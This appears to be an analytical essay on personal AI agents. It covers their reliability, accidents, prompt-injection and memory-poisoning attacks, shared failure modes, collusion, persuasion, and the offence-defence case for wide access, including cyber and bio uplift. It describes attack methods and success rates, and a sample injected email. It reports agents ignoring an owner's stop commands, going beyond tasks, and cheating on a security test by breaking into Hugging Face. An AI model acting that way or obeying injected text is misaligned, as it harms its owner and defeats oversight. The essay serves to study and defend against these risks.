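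METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 27 hours. Agents also often fail at tasks close to their horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon is just over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of such tasks, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An owner who can't tell beforehand whether the agent will succeed still has to check the result.

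METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most work, with full instructions and answers that a program can score. A program can't score a trip to Lisbon, because a hotel that suits one traveller may be too noisy or too far from the conference for another.

### Work that still needs a person

Agents complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's figures might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents inside the company finish research tasks alone. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving models.

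By these figures, the real tasks that an agent completes half the time are closer to two hours long than 27. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the length at 80 per cent reliability at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to the job, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster, but Naam points out that this can't explain all of it. Eighty per cent is also a low standard for a personal agent, since few people would keep one that spoiled one trip in five.

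*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models matched a contractor.

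METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wanted and often goes beyond the task, a fault that matters even more for a personal agent.

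An agent with standing permission acts without asking, so it constantly has to guess what its owner wants. Owners therefore have good reason to widen its permissions for some tasks before others, starting with work they can easily check or undo, such as filing receipts rather than answering a landlord.

### How far the two modes converge

An owner can also limit an agent without approving each step, for example with the €900 cap in the Lisbon example, or by restricting it to refundable bookings or to hotels where the owner has stayed before. Once set, these limits take none of the owner's time, so owners are under much less pressure to drop them than to drop approvals. They sometimes cost money, because the cheapest ticket is often not refundable. Drexler's bounded services could survive in this form, with a general agent working within narrow permissions that its owner chose.

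Personal agents are starting to do nearly as much without being asked as the autonomous systems that companies run for themselves. They can also use the same model, since every paid Claude plan includes Fable 5.2. The systems inside laboratories are still less independent than people commonly think. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and found that staff used AI mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that these would soon play a larger part.

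OpenAI's researchers still use agents on a much larger scale than subscribers do. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. A subscriber with a Dot pays $20 a month, or $2,400 over ten years. The gap in use may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because a subscription may include more use than its fee would buy at list prices.

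A personal agent answers to its owner and works in the owner's accounts, while a research agent at OpenAI answers to the company and may launch training runs for models that millions of people will later use.

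## How personal agents could cause harm that no user intends

An agent that works in its owner's accounts can do damage even when the owner means well and nobody attacks it. In late January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up the agent OpenClaw to email him a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenClaw User Says AI Went Rogue, Highlighting Risks of Agents*. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the software was unfinished and meant for people who understand the risks.

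Summer Yue presumably did understand them, since she is Meta's director of alignment. Accounts differ on what her OpenClaw agent did in February. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists only an attempt to delete them. According to the OECD, the agent broke a safety rule she had set and ignored her remote commands to stop, so she had to go to the computer.

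The likely cause was the size of Yue's inbox. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long task reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier text. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that this happened while the agent was working on her inbox. Compression can drop an instruction, which would explain why the agent stopped following her rule. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files.

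Accidents with Muse have had more to do with permissions. Matt Robb, a YouTuber, asked his Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace, and it gave his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb first thought the agent had gone rogue, but later found that he had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time" for a message template that contained the address, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. Jason Aten, a columnist, discovered that Muse's Mac app had copied his text messages, although he was sure he had refused permission. A Meta executive replied that people have to opt in. Aten answered that if he had done so without knowing, the design was bad.

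Yue's agent ran on her own computer and Robb's ran in Meta's data centre, but both did harm through access their owners had given them. Where an agent runs matters more once something has gone wrong, because Meta can stop a hosted agent or correct a confusing menu for everyone, whereas Yue had nobody she could ask for help.

### Text that an agent takes for instructions

A language model receives its developer's rules, its owner's request and the email it is reading as one stream of tokens, whereas an ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes. Only the model's training helps it distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. An attacker can therefore hide instructions, known as a prompt injection, in an email, web page or shared document and wait for an agent to read them. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password, and the owner doesn't have to make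 a mistake.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of an email whose hidden text directs an agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the sender. The attack requires an agent that can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out, a combination security specialists call the "lethal trifecta". Taking away any one of these abilities, for instance by letting the agent write only to approved addresses, blocks the theft. But an agent needs all three to answer its owner's email.

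*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that produced the largest public measurement of this vulnerability. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from 2025 in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if it made the model do something harmful and left no sign of it in the model's reply to the user. In one scenario, the user asks whether any emails are urgent, and a fake marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

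Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stranger could expect lower rates, because the contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action to trigger. But emails cost almost nothing to send. An attacker who emailed the owners of 10 million agents and succeeded one time in 2,000, a tenth of the lowest rate, would still hijack 5,000 agents.

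An agent's memory can make the damage last, because personal agents keep notes about their owners and reread them at the start of each session. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a single email to try to plant a false note, stop the agent from mentioning the change in its reply, and influence its answers in a later session. All three steps succeeded in 87.5 per cent of background runs with OpenClaw on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 per cent with an agent that used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. One planted note was a false claim that the user's bank-transfer limit had gone up to $10,000. The researchers started each run with the email already in the inbox, so the rates don't account for emails that a spam filter would have blocked.

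These rates are much higher than the competition's, partly because the attackers differed. The competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, while the memory experiment used emails from a model trained for this one purpose. A determined attacker would be more like that model.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic reports that this was where its Opus 5 model made the largest safety gains for agents. Every attack failed in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the firm that ran the competition, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent with Anthropic's previous Opus model.

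OpenAI's results are less even. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resists attacks that arrive in the chat itself but does worse when they come through tools and outside content, which supply most of what a personal agent reads. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. A filter that looks for suspicious commands can miss a polite, plausible request from someone posing as an accountant.

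Some defences work even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's command into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Text from a stranger's email can then supply a value in the program but can't add a step. According to Meta (2026), Muse pays with a single-use card number, so a hijacked agent can't leak the real one. Such limits also restrict what an agent can do for its owner, so companies combine them with filters and with training the model to resist attacks.

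Even a careful combination can have gaps. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that in November 2026 researchers found a chain of flaws in Muse that let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats.

Running the agent at home does not prevent hijacking, because the dangerous text arrives with the owner's email wherever the model runs. Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) demonstrates this with the writer's attack on his own OpenClaw agent through a throwaway email account. The agent used a model on his own hardware.

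A home agent is probably easier to hijack, since its owner has to use an open-weight model. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model and tried them on the other models. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Weights | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Open | 30% |
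| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

Some closed models were as easy to hijack as the open ones, so keeping weights secret is not what protects a model. Dziemian and colleagues think the way a developer trains a model matters more than its general ability. All the open models in the table are far too large to run on a phone. Within the Claude family, the smaller models were easier to hijack, which suggests that models small enough for a phone may be more vulnerable.

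Hijacking an agent that runs on the user's own computer can also do more damage. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* describes how researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs used a manipulated document to gain lasting control of OpenClaw and then of the computer it ran on. Muse runs in a separate virtual machine, which would contain such an attack better. A central provider can also watch for new kinds of attack across all its users and block them quickly, which the programmer Simon Willison sees as an advantage for OpenAI. The first victims would still be harmed. A local agent is safer from theft only if its owner keeps it offline or stops it from contacting strangers, and a hosted agent could also be stopped from contacting strangers.

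### One flaw in millions of agents

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then airlines, banks and hospitals had lost their systems, and technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

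Personal agents could fail in the same way at the same time, because millions of them use the same model and surrounding software. If Muse reached the billion people Meta hopes for and an update made one in a hundred of their agents misread payment requests, 10 million people would have the problem, and banks and shops would have to deal with all of them at once.

A change in a model's judgement may be harder to notice than a crash. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The update had passed the company's automated tests, and people in a small trial had seemed to like it. Releasing an update to a few users first, the usual precaution after the CrowdStrike outage, is therefore better at catching crashes than faults that users like.

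An attacker can also exploit a weakness that many agents share. In the hijacking competition, one template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models from several companies. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness comes from how developers in general train models to follow instructions. If so, choosing a different company's agent protects a user less than one would expect. When they repeated successful attacks against the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again, so an email that hijacks one agent has a good chance of hijacking other copies of it.

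One fault in a company's chatbot has already exposed many accounts. In spring 2026, attackers persuaded Meta's AI assistant to change the email addresses on other people's Instagram accounts and reset their passwords, according to Dataconomy. The fault affected accounts without a second login step. Telegram users had discussed it since March, and Meta fixed it around the start of June without disclosing how many accounts it had affected. The assistant was not a personal agent, but like one, it could change accounts and be misled by the text it read.

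Hijacked agents could also infect one another. An agent that has taken orders from an email can send that email to everyone in its owner's address book, and some of those people have agents too. The attack spreads if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average:

number of contacts with agents × chance that each attack succeeds > 1

At the competition's rate for Claude Opus 4.5, an agent would need more than 200 such contacts, and at the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro it would need 12. Few people know 200 others with a personal agent today, but many would if agents became as common as smartphones. Spam filters and required approval for every email would slow the spread. But an attack that had already worked on one agent would probably succeed at a higher rate than these averages against other agents using the same model.

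CrowdStrike's software ran on its customers' own machines, but a bad update could still crash many of them at once because one company could update them all. Running locally also slowed recovery, because someone had to visit the crashed computers, whereas OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o from its data centres. Local agents would be less likely to fail on the same day if their owners chose different models and installed updates at different times. However, owners who postpone bad updates also postpone good ones, and the developer of a downloaded model cannot recall copies with a dangerous flaw, so known flaws could persist for years.

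### Agents dealing with other agents

Agents that each work properly can still produce a bad result together. Suppose 10,000 people each ask an agent to get a table at the same popular restaurant, and each agent checks for cancellations every ten seconds. The restaurant's booking site then receives 1,000 requests a second and may stop working for everybody, although no user intended this.

Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted such outcomes into three kinds in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In *miscoordination*, agents have compatible goals but fail to coordinate their actions, as at the restaurant. In *conflict*, agents with different goals end up worse off than if they had reached an agreement. *Collusion* is cooperation that harms someone else, such as when sellers' agents keep prices high. Making each agent more loyal to its owner,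 as Zuckerberg proposes, does nothing to prevent miscoordination and may worsen conflict and collusion.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 agents acted for businesses. Each customer's agent received a request, searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for an offer. The strongest models got customers close to the best possible value when the search gave them ideal options, but did much worse as the market grew.

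The models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying faster gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If real agents kept this bias, businesses would have to compete on speed, even though no customer had asked for that, and those that spent money on better food or workmanship could lose customers to those that spent it on faster software. People also take shortcuts when they shop, but their shortcuts vary, while agents running on the same model would all take the same one.

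The market was artificial, and newer agents may compare offers more carefully than these 2025 models did. Developers can also train away this bias once they know about it. It would be harder to find in advance every such habit that does harm only when millions of agents share it.

Sellers' agents can raise prices without anyone intending to form a cartel. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents set prices in simulated markets and told them to seek profit, without suggesting that they cooperate. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and apparently innocent differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A shopkeeper could give such instructions in good faith. Competition law mostly applies to agreements between people, and in this case there would be no such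 agreement.

Methods for supervising a single agent work poorly for a group. The Frontier Model Forum notes that agents running in parallel share information and influence one another, which makes it impractical for a person to review each output. An owner who read every message in their agent's negotiation would still see only one of the thousands of negotiations that together moved a price.

These harms can arise wherever the agents run, because they come from interactions between agents. A provider that hosts many agents could notice 10,000 of them querying one restaurant and stagger their requests, but it might also be tempted to favour businesses that pay it. Owners of local agents avoid that conflict of interest but would need common rules to coordinate, such as a standard signal that websites could send when agents should slow down.

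A phone-sized model could also be a handicap in bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had different models negotiate purchases for buyers and sellers. They found that the choice of model significantly affected the deal a person got and that some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. If a person chooses a phone-sized agent for privacy and it is a year or two behind the shop's agent, they may therefore get slightly worse prices, probably without noticing.

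### Influence and dependence

A personal agent has information about its owner's habits, worries and finances, and it selects which flights, articles or messages the owner sees first. It could steer the owner's choices without lying, even if its developer never planned it, for example because training rewarded answers that people liked.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues measured how much personal knowledge helps a model persuade. They had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64 per cent of the time when it had those facts. Without them, it had no significant advantage over people.

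In a much larger experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also tended to make its claims less accurate. This suggests that how a developer trains a model affects its persuasiveness more than the information it has about the user.

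Neither experiment resembles using an agent that has read its owner's email for a year. The participants had short conversations with a stranger about public issues and knew that someone was trying to change their minds. An owner has no such warning when an agent books the first of two similar hotels. An agent's repeated small choices may influence its owner more than one good argument would, or the owner may overrule choices they dislike. Nobody has measured this over years because agents of this kind are only months old.

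Developers' own tests would probably miss influence that builds up slowly. Anthropic checks its models for political bias with 1,350 pairs of prompts that present opposing views on the same topic. Its Mythos 5.1 model treated both sides even-handedly 98.3 per cent of the time, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. This is good evidence about single answers, but an agent that gave balanced answers would pass even if it always put the same newspaper at the top of its owner's morning digest.

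The evidence on dependence comes mainly from chatbots. In a four-week experiment by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used versions of ChatGPT that differed in voice and in how personal the conversations were. Those who chose to use it more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. The researchers assigned the version but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than the reverse.

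Petter Bae Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, worries about a loss that such studies of individuals can't detect. People used to ask a neighbour or a friend of a friend about a job, a plumber or a form, and they kept up these loose ties partly because they needed them. An agent is available at any hour, and the user owes it nothing in return. Brandtzaeg accepts that this can be vital for someone isolated or overworked. He fears that if everyone relies on an agent, people will gradually stop maintaining the contacts that communities depend on, even though each person is better served. His argument is speculative and gives no figures, but it has the same structure as the restaurant example.

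Dependence also makes the other failures worse. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* compares AI to motorways, which cities find hard to remove even where they have damaged neighbourhoods, because too many people rely on them. Someone who has let an agent handle every bill for five years may not know which companies to pay when a faulty update stops it. The more people depend on a flawed agent in this way, the harder it becomes for its provider to switch it off while looking for the fault.

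Developers can influence how attached people become to their agents. Anthropic found that, in conversations about eating disorders, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. The company considers this an improvement because it may encourage people to seek other support. A company that earns more when people spend more time with its agent has a reason to train the agent to do the opposite.

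An agent that runs on its owner's computer gives a company fewer opportunities to steer the owner. Nobody can quietly adjust it to favour a shop that pays commission, and it can store what it knows about the owner on that computer. It keeps the habits it learned in training, though, so a model that learned to flatter users will still flatter its owner. Owners may also trust it more because it is theirs, and may come to depend on it as much as they would on a hosted agent. But they can keep it unchanged, which matters most to those who depend on it heavily.

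## Whether giving powerful AI to everyone keeps its users in check

Some owners will use a capable agent to hurt people on purpose. Advocates of wide distribution reply that potential victims and the police will have agents too, so the well-meaning majority can restrain the attackers. This argument predates ChatGPT, and much of their safety case depends on it.

### From Dr Evil to the superintelligent lawyer

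OpenAI's founders made the argument when they announced the organisation in December 2015. Their website, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". Sam Altman had suggested the idea to Elon Musk that June in an email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that proposed creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment".

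In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked Sam Altman and Elon Musk whether a Dr Evil could use their work. Altman answered that most people are good and already keep the dangerous ones in check by acting together, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr Evil got hold of it. Musk also thought that having many AIs was probably better than having a few.

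Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in the essay Meta published in August 2026, using three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to find and fix the weaknesses in every system. If only one business had superintelligence, it would crush its competitors, but the market would be livelier than today's if every business had it.

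The lawyer and the business are the easier examples. A court has a judge and fixed rules, both sides know they are in a dispute, and the loser can often appeal. A business that loses customers can try to win them back. Giving each side equal AI would make both contests fairer. But Zuckerberg plans to auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant might still have the better lawyer.

Hacking is different because the attacker chooses the time and the target, and the victim may not know that an attack is under way. The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier when both sides have it. If the balance favours attackers, giving everyone equally powerful AI makes everyone less safe.

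Zuckerberg seems to recognise this, because his section on misuse no longer relies on equality. He writes that defenders will have more computing power, which will let them get more intelligence from the same models, and that they will sometimes have better models too. He says society makes sure that the people who keep bad actors in check are always stronger. This gives the advantage to police forces, armies and large companies, which is quite different from a balance of power among individuals.

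The argument therefore holds only if defenders have AI at least as good as the attackers', they act before an attack does its damage, and the world can recover from any attack that gets through.

### A billion users

A simple calculation gives an idea of how good the defences would have to be. Suppose each of *N* users has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

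1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a billion users and a *p* of one in a billion, the result is 63 per cent. These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real ones.

A one-in-a-billion chance that a user will commit mass murder is an average over people who are mostly harmless. It would be the right figure if one user in a million wanted to commit mass murder and one in a thousand of those could do so with AI's help. A billion users would then include a thousand would-be attackers.

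If defences stop a share *d* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, each user's chance falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*).

| Share of attacks stopped | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Stopping 99 per cent of attacks reduces the risk as much as cutting the number of users from a billion to ten million. So Zuckerberg is right that strong defences can make up for a very large number of users. But stopping 90 per cent, which would be impressive against most crimes, still leaves a catastrophe more likely than not within a decade.

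Giving powerful AI to only one controller is also risky, because that controller could abuse it, for instance by seizing power. If the chance of this is 10 per cent over ten years, giving the AI to a billion users is less likely to end in disaster only if defences stop about 99 per cent of attacks. That threshold falls to 93 per cent if the chance of abuse is 50 per cent, and rises to 99.9 per cent if it is 1 per cent. In practice, several companies and states would probably have powerful AI. If there are five controllers, each with a 10 per cent chance of abusing their power, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent, though the others might be able to stop it.

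The comparison counts a ruined city and a permanent dictatorship as one disaster each, though they plainly aren't equally bad. It also assumes that users act independently, but a war or a recipe circulating online could prompt many attacks in the same week, when defenders were busiest.

The value of *d* depends partly on how people get their AI. A company that hosts a billion personal agents can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, and these measures count towards *d*. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it until it no longer refuses, so any protection has to come from other defences. A billion users of hosted agents are therefore less dangerous than a billion owners of equally capable weights, unless the provider has promised not to look at what its users do.

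### A head start for defenders

The balance-of-power argument should apply well to software, because one fix, or *patch*, can protect everyone who installs it. In 2026 Anthropic ran something close to a trial of giving defenders better AI than attackers. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. It withheld the model from the public but gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, through Project Glasswing.

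An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop an *exploit*, a way of using the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, learned of only one minor flaw from it, along with four false alarms.

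Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and Anthropic still found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Another flaw, in a security library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website.

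The effect is visible in public records of software flaws. The table gives totals for high- and critical-severity flaws in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers every organisation that reports to the main international list.

| Month | Serious flaws published |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 1,634 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 |
| July 2026 | 5,421 |
| September 2026 | 7,748 |
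| November 2026 | 7,995 |

Reporting habits vary between organisations, so Epoch AI (2026) also tracks 21 of the most important ones separately. It found that these 21 published about 1,550 serious flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Better models explain only part of the increase, because defenders were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May.

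A published flaw makes people safer only once someone has fixed it, and the results for fixing flaws are much weaker. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12 per cent. In May it had been 75 out of 530, or 14 per cent, though that count included only serious flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI.

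The 12 per cent figure is probably too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but a patch protects only the people who install it. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic is keeping most of the details secret for now because publishing them would help attackers, but it does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can check later that it has not altered them.

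Companies that fix their own code patch flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use, which gives some support to Zuckerberg's view that wide access helps defenders. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* also mentions a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

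But an attacker only has to find and exploit one flaw, while defenders have to confirm each flaw, report it, write a patch and persuade people to install it. Giving more people a strong model helps them find more flaws, but defenders are now held back by the steps that come after. This could change once AI can write and test patches that maintainers trust. Zuckerberg expects AI to eventually make most code verifiably secure, and Anthropic also expects software to become much safer. Both accept that the period before then is risky, but they disagree about who should have the strongest models during it.

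The head start was also short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 nearly matched an early version of Mythos Preview on hacking tests, though the version Glasswing's partners used was considerably better. In May, Anthropic said it expected many companies to have equally capable models soon, and that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards to release them safely.

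Closed models can also do damage, and open ones may help repair it. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, while trying to cheat on a security test. Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face then relied on open models to patch its systems.

### What AI adds to a biological attack

A defense against a new virus can't be sent out like a software patch. Regulators first approved a COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast, and manufacturers then had to make and deliver billions of doses. People can die before a vaccine reaches them. Biology is therefore the hardest test for the balance-of-power argument, and none of Zuckerberg's three thought experiments is about it.

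How much AI helps an attacker is uncertain. In the largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the best models of mid-2025 with some of their safeguards turned off. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

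The AI group did somewhat better at the intermediate stages, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial reliably shows what mid-2025 models could do for novices, but it probably understates what current ones can do. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 do better. The trial's result therefore may not mean that practical skill, which people pick up only by working in a laboratory, is a strong barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock,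 Mak et al., 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks.

AI makes a larger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary, gives the underlying scores as about 17 and 5 per cent. That ratio is smaller than 4.16, and even the novices with AI got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so an agent that does the computer work itself might help an attacker more than these figures suggest.

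People with some training may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). They are far fewer than novices, but they start much closer to being able to carry out an attack.

Providers of hosted models have some defences that they lose once a model is open. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind monitor accounts, block suspicious requests and vet users who want access to advanced capabilities. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), Anthropic described five cases in September in which it had blocked scientists who were using Claude for worrying research. Anthropic could notice this research only because it could see what the scientists were doing with Claude.

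However, these defences sometimes fail. The Irish Times also reports on University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in part to design explosive devices. Most of these are hosted products whose makers forbid such use.

Britain is now trying to put defenders first in biology. It has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Even if it finds treatments quickly, somebody still has to test, manufacture and distribute them.

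Zuckerberg's own proposals partly reflect this difficulty. He wants governments to approve treatments faster and to control the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, which he thinks will be easier than controlling knowledge. Physical controls could stop an attacker regardless of which model they had used. He also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

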